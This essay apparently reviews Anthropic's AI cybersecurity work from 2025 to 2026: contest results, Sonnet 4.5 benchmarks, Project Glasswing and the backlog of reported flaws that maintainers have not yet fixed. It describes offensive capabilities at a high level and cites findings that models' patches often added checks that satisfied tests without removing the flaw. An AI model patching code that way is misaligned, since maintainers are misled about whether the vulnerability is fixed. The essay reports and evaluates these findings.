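DARPA (2025) listed Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, among the planned speakers on the AIxCC stage at DEF CON in August 2025. At the same conference, Anthropic researcher Keane Lucas gave a talk about seven other contests in which Anthropic itself had entered Claude, mostly against human teams.

### Claude in seven other contests

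Five of the seven were capture-the-flag contests, in which competitors solve security puzzles. The other two were rounds of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), in which teams keep a network running while the organisers attack it. Anthropic gave these results:

| Contest in 2025 | Claude's place | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| CCDC western qualifier, February | 10th of 28 | – |
| PicoCTF, March | 297th of 10,460 | 32 of 41 |
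| HackTheBox AI vs Human, March | 30th of 161 | 19 of 20 |
| CCDC western regional, March | 6th of 9 | – |
| PlaidCTF, April | not given | none |
| DEF CON qualifier, April | not given | none |
| Airbnb's contest for technology companies, June | 39th of about 180 | 15 of 30 |

Anthropic wrote that Claude often placed in the top 25%, which it did in three of the seven competitions. Its best placing was at PicoCTF, a contest aimed at high schools, where nearly 4,000 teams solved nothing. PlaidCTF was much harder, and about 70% of the teams there did no better than Claude.

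Claude solved easy puzzles quickly and then got stuck. In the Airbnb contest, it solved 13 puzzles in the first hour and two more over the next two days. At HackTheBox, the researcher in charge was moving house and started Claude 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculated that an on-time start would have moved it from fourth to first among the eight AI teams.

Claude also failed in odd ways. One CCDC server showed every visitor an animated aquarium drawn in text characters. The animation filled Claude's context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once, and Claude lost track of its task. In the CCDC qualifier, the organisers attacked Claude less aggressively than they attacked the human teams, which makes its tenth place hard to interpret.

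Unlike AIxCC, which tested finding and repairing flaws in source code, these contests mostly tested attack and network defence. Anthropic concluded from them that AI would make simple attacks easier to automate, and that defenders would be worse off at least in the near term. It called for more research on AI for defence.

### The "inflection point" of October 2025

Two months later, Anthropic was more hopeful about defence. "We believe we are now at an inflection point", it wrote in *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), using a phrase from the headline of DARPA's August announcement.

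Anthropic listed AIxCC first among the signs of this change. Teams had used language models, including Claude, to examine millions of lines of code and found unknown flaws as well as planted ones. Anthropic also pointed to other AI companies whose models were finding new vulnerabilities, and to attackers it had caught using Claude. One was a criminal who had run a large data-extortion scheme that would previously have taken a whole team.

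Anthropic's claim about AIxCC is accurate and modest. Anthropic did not give any team's score or estimate how much of the work Claude had done. It also did not mention that the finalists spent more on Claude than on any other model, though spending would have shown only what the teams bought.

AIxCC supported the argument with evidence that Anthropic's own tests could not provide, because an outside body set the task and judged the results, and the competing systems had to repair real software unattended. The competition is weaker evidence of a sudden change in the models, because the budgets and rules also changed between the semifinal and the final. It is not evidence about Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model Anthropic was promoting in October, because that model came out after the final.

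### The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic relied on its own tests for Sonnet 4.5. A small research team had worked on the model's ability to find and patch flaws, but avoided improving skills that clearly favour attackers, such as writing malware.

The first test, Cybench, is a set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, of which Anthropic used 37. A puzzle counted as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5%, or about 28 puzzles, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, had solved 35.9%. In one puzzle, Claude took 38 minutes to extract malicious software from recorded network traffic and decrypt it, which Anthropic estimated would take a skilled person at least an hour. These skills are useful to a security analyst, but Cybench does not measure the ability to fix vulnerabilities.

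CyberGym is closer to AIxCC. The model receives a general description of a known flaw in a real open-source project and has to trigger the flaw. In AIxCC's terms, the model has to produce a proof of vulnerability, with the description as a hint. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 28.9% of the flaws with a limit of $2 per flaw. With that limit removed and 30 attempts allowed, it succeeded on 66.7%, at about $45 per flaw.

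Anthropic argued that the second figure was more realistic because an attacker can keep trying. That is reasonable for this task, since a crash shows which attempt worked. The model's success also varied widely between flaws, and it failed all 30 attempts on a third of them. If the flaws had all been equally hard, a 28.9% chance per attempt would have led to success on practically every one within 30 attempts.

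Sonnet 4.5's training data may also have included some of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, since they were already known. Trail of Bits had raised the same objection to AIxCC's first format. A separate part of CyberGym avoids the problem by counting new vulnerabilities. Sonnet 4.5 found one in 5% of projects with a single attempt and in over 33% with 30 attempts.

The last test, which Anthropic called preliminary, was of patching. Sonnet 4.5 wrote patches for CyberGym flaws, and Claude then compared them with human-written patches and judged 15% to be equivalent. The actual share of correct patches could be higher, because a correct patch may differ from the human one, or lower, because a model grading its own work may be too lenient. Anthropic's staff read a sample of the highest-scoring patches and agreed that they matched, but this checks only for lenient grading.

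Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed about half of the AIxCC flaws in the laboratory, but its patches did not have to match anyone else's, so the 15% does not mean that Sonnet 4.5 was worse at repair.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) puts the best models' CyberGym scores at over 85%, up from under 20% at the start of 2025.

### Project Glasswing

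In early 2026 Anthropic moved from benchmarks to software that people use. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity. The ratings show how serious the bugs were, which was unclear for AIxCC's zero-days because the competition accepted any reliable crash.

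A month later, on 7 April, Anthropic launched *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme that gave selected organisations a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their software for flaws. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits alone could be worth about 180 times what Anthropic gave the AIxCC teams according to DARPA's figures, or somewhat less than 100 times according to Axios, which reported a higher figure of more than $1 million. Anthropic also had far more control than in AIxCC, since it chose the participants, supplied the model and published most of the figures.

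Anthropic's examples went beyond anything in AIxCC. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. AIxCC did not test this second skill, because its systems only had to make a program fail.

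The launch announcement refers to DARPA's 2016 contest. Anthropic wrote that "ten years after the first DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge", AI models were becoming competitive with the best people at finding and exploiting flaws. The announcement does not mention AIxCC, a more recent contest in which Anthropic's own model had played a large part.

By then Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Defense Department, DARPA's parent agency. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to ease restrictions on using its products for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The White House then ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products. A judge temporarily blocked both measures in late March, and the government said it would appeal, according to Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s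 Mythos rollout* (2026). There is no evidence that the dispute explains the omission of AIxCC.

Anthropic also worked on projects with the Department of Energy. In a post on cyber defence, it mentions the department's Genesis Mission and earlier work with the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear risks.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

On 22 May, Anthropic published the first results in an update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). It reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

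Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Some of the delay was normal, because maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic may also have missed unannounced fixes. But it admitted it was adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem", and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

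In real projects, a maintainer has to understand the report, check the patch and release a new version. AIxCC did not test these steps, and its average of 45 minutes per patch did not include them. Anthropic put the average time to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview at two weeks.

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing and promised to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches.

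Maintainers have reason to doubt such patches. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a paper by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password manager company 1Password, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 on six recent flaws. A patch counted as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program did. Both models had low success rates. They often protected only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause of the flaw.

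The test was difficult. It used complex flaws, and in some scenarios the researchers gave the models incomplete or incorrect information. Still, the errors resemble those that experts had found in Claude's patches for the AIxCC flaws. Neither test included Mythos Preview.

In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced more funding, a $35 million fund for open-source security. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission, a long-term programme for critical infrastructure and open-source software, the two concerns that had led DARPA to set up AIxCC. Anthropic conceded that, despite all the flaws Glasswing had uncovered, "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

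The Cyber Mission includes OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects at their maintainers' request. Anthropic explained that its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months, but that people had been able to review only about 6,000.

### The count in November 2026

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, reviewed the 2 November version. He found 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) in Infosecurity Magazine. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew of.

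Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure on its dashboard for the same date, with 629 flaws patched out of 5,087 reported, across 680 projects. According to Cornelißen's comparison in *Glasswing* (2026), the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while the ledger marks only 217 of them as "fixed". The 629 is therefore the better measure of repair, though it is still only 12% of the reported flaws.

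VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also compares the 217 with all 37,966 possible flaws that Claude had found. That comparison is unfair, because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Garrity's comparison over time is more worrying for Anthropic. Between 8 September and 2 November, the total grew by nearly 12,000, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

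The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Outside security firms had reviewed only a sixth of the findings (6,376) and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines that rate to include duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports without an outside review, in some cases because they had asked for everything.

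The maintainer of curl, one of the programs used in the AIxCC final, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, of the 34 that were public by November, curl had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet decided on nine. The team lost points for wrong submissions in AIxCC, whereas wrong reports to curl took up the maintainers' time.

### What the finalists did next

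The AIxCC finalists also turned to real software, with much less money. When DARPA announced the winners, it and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that applied their technology to software used in critical infrastructure. Each team could win up to $200,000, with a limit of $10,000 per project.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that by the end of the scheme in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite. DARPA had awarded $830,000 of the prize money. That is $10,000 per vulnerability, which is hard to reconcile with a limit per project unless several teams earned prizes for the same projects.

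The figure of 83 counts flaws found, so it is not comparable with the 629 flaws that maintainers patched after Anthropic's reports. Anthropic's programme was clearly larger, but neither set of figures shows how much a finished repair cost.

The finalists also struggled to get people to use their work. Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators of critical infrastructure, because some did not understand the technology and others could not get permission to try it. Trail of Bits had more success with a project on medical devices for the US health department. Georgia Tech (2026) announced in April that Team Atlanta was turning its winning system into a tool for open-source projects.

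Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that Mythos Preview was "very cool", but that "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now". He was right that automated bug-finding was not new, since AIxCC had demonstrated it eight months earlier. But the jump in Firefox fixes suggests that Mythos Preview was a large improvement on earlier models.

The finalists also argued that their tools were far cheaper. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits likened searching for flaws with Claude to eating at an expensive restaurant with no prices on the menu. He warned that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 and get little useful information.

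Both men have an interest in the comparison. Theori sells its system, now called Xint, and Trail of Bits promotes Buttercup but has chosen not to sell it. Their systems also ran on commercial models in the final, so any saving came from using those models more sparingly. Trail of Bits spent about $750 on each of the final's 53 projects, roughly half of which went to Anthropic.
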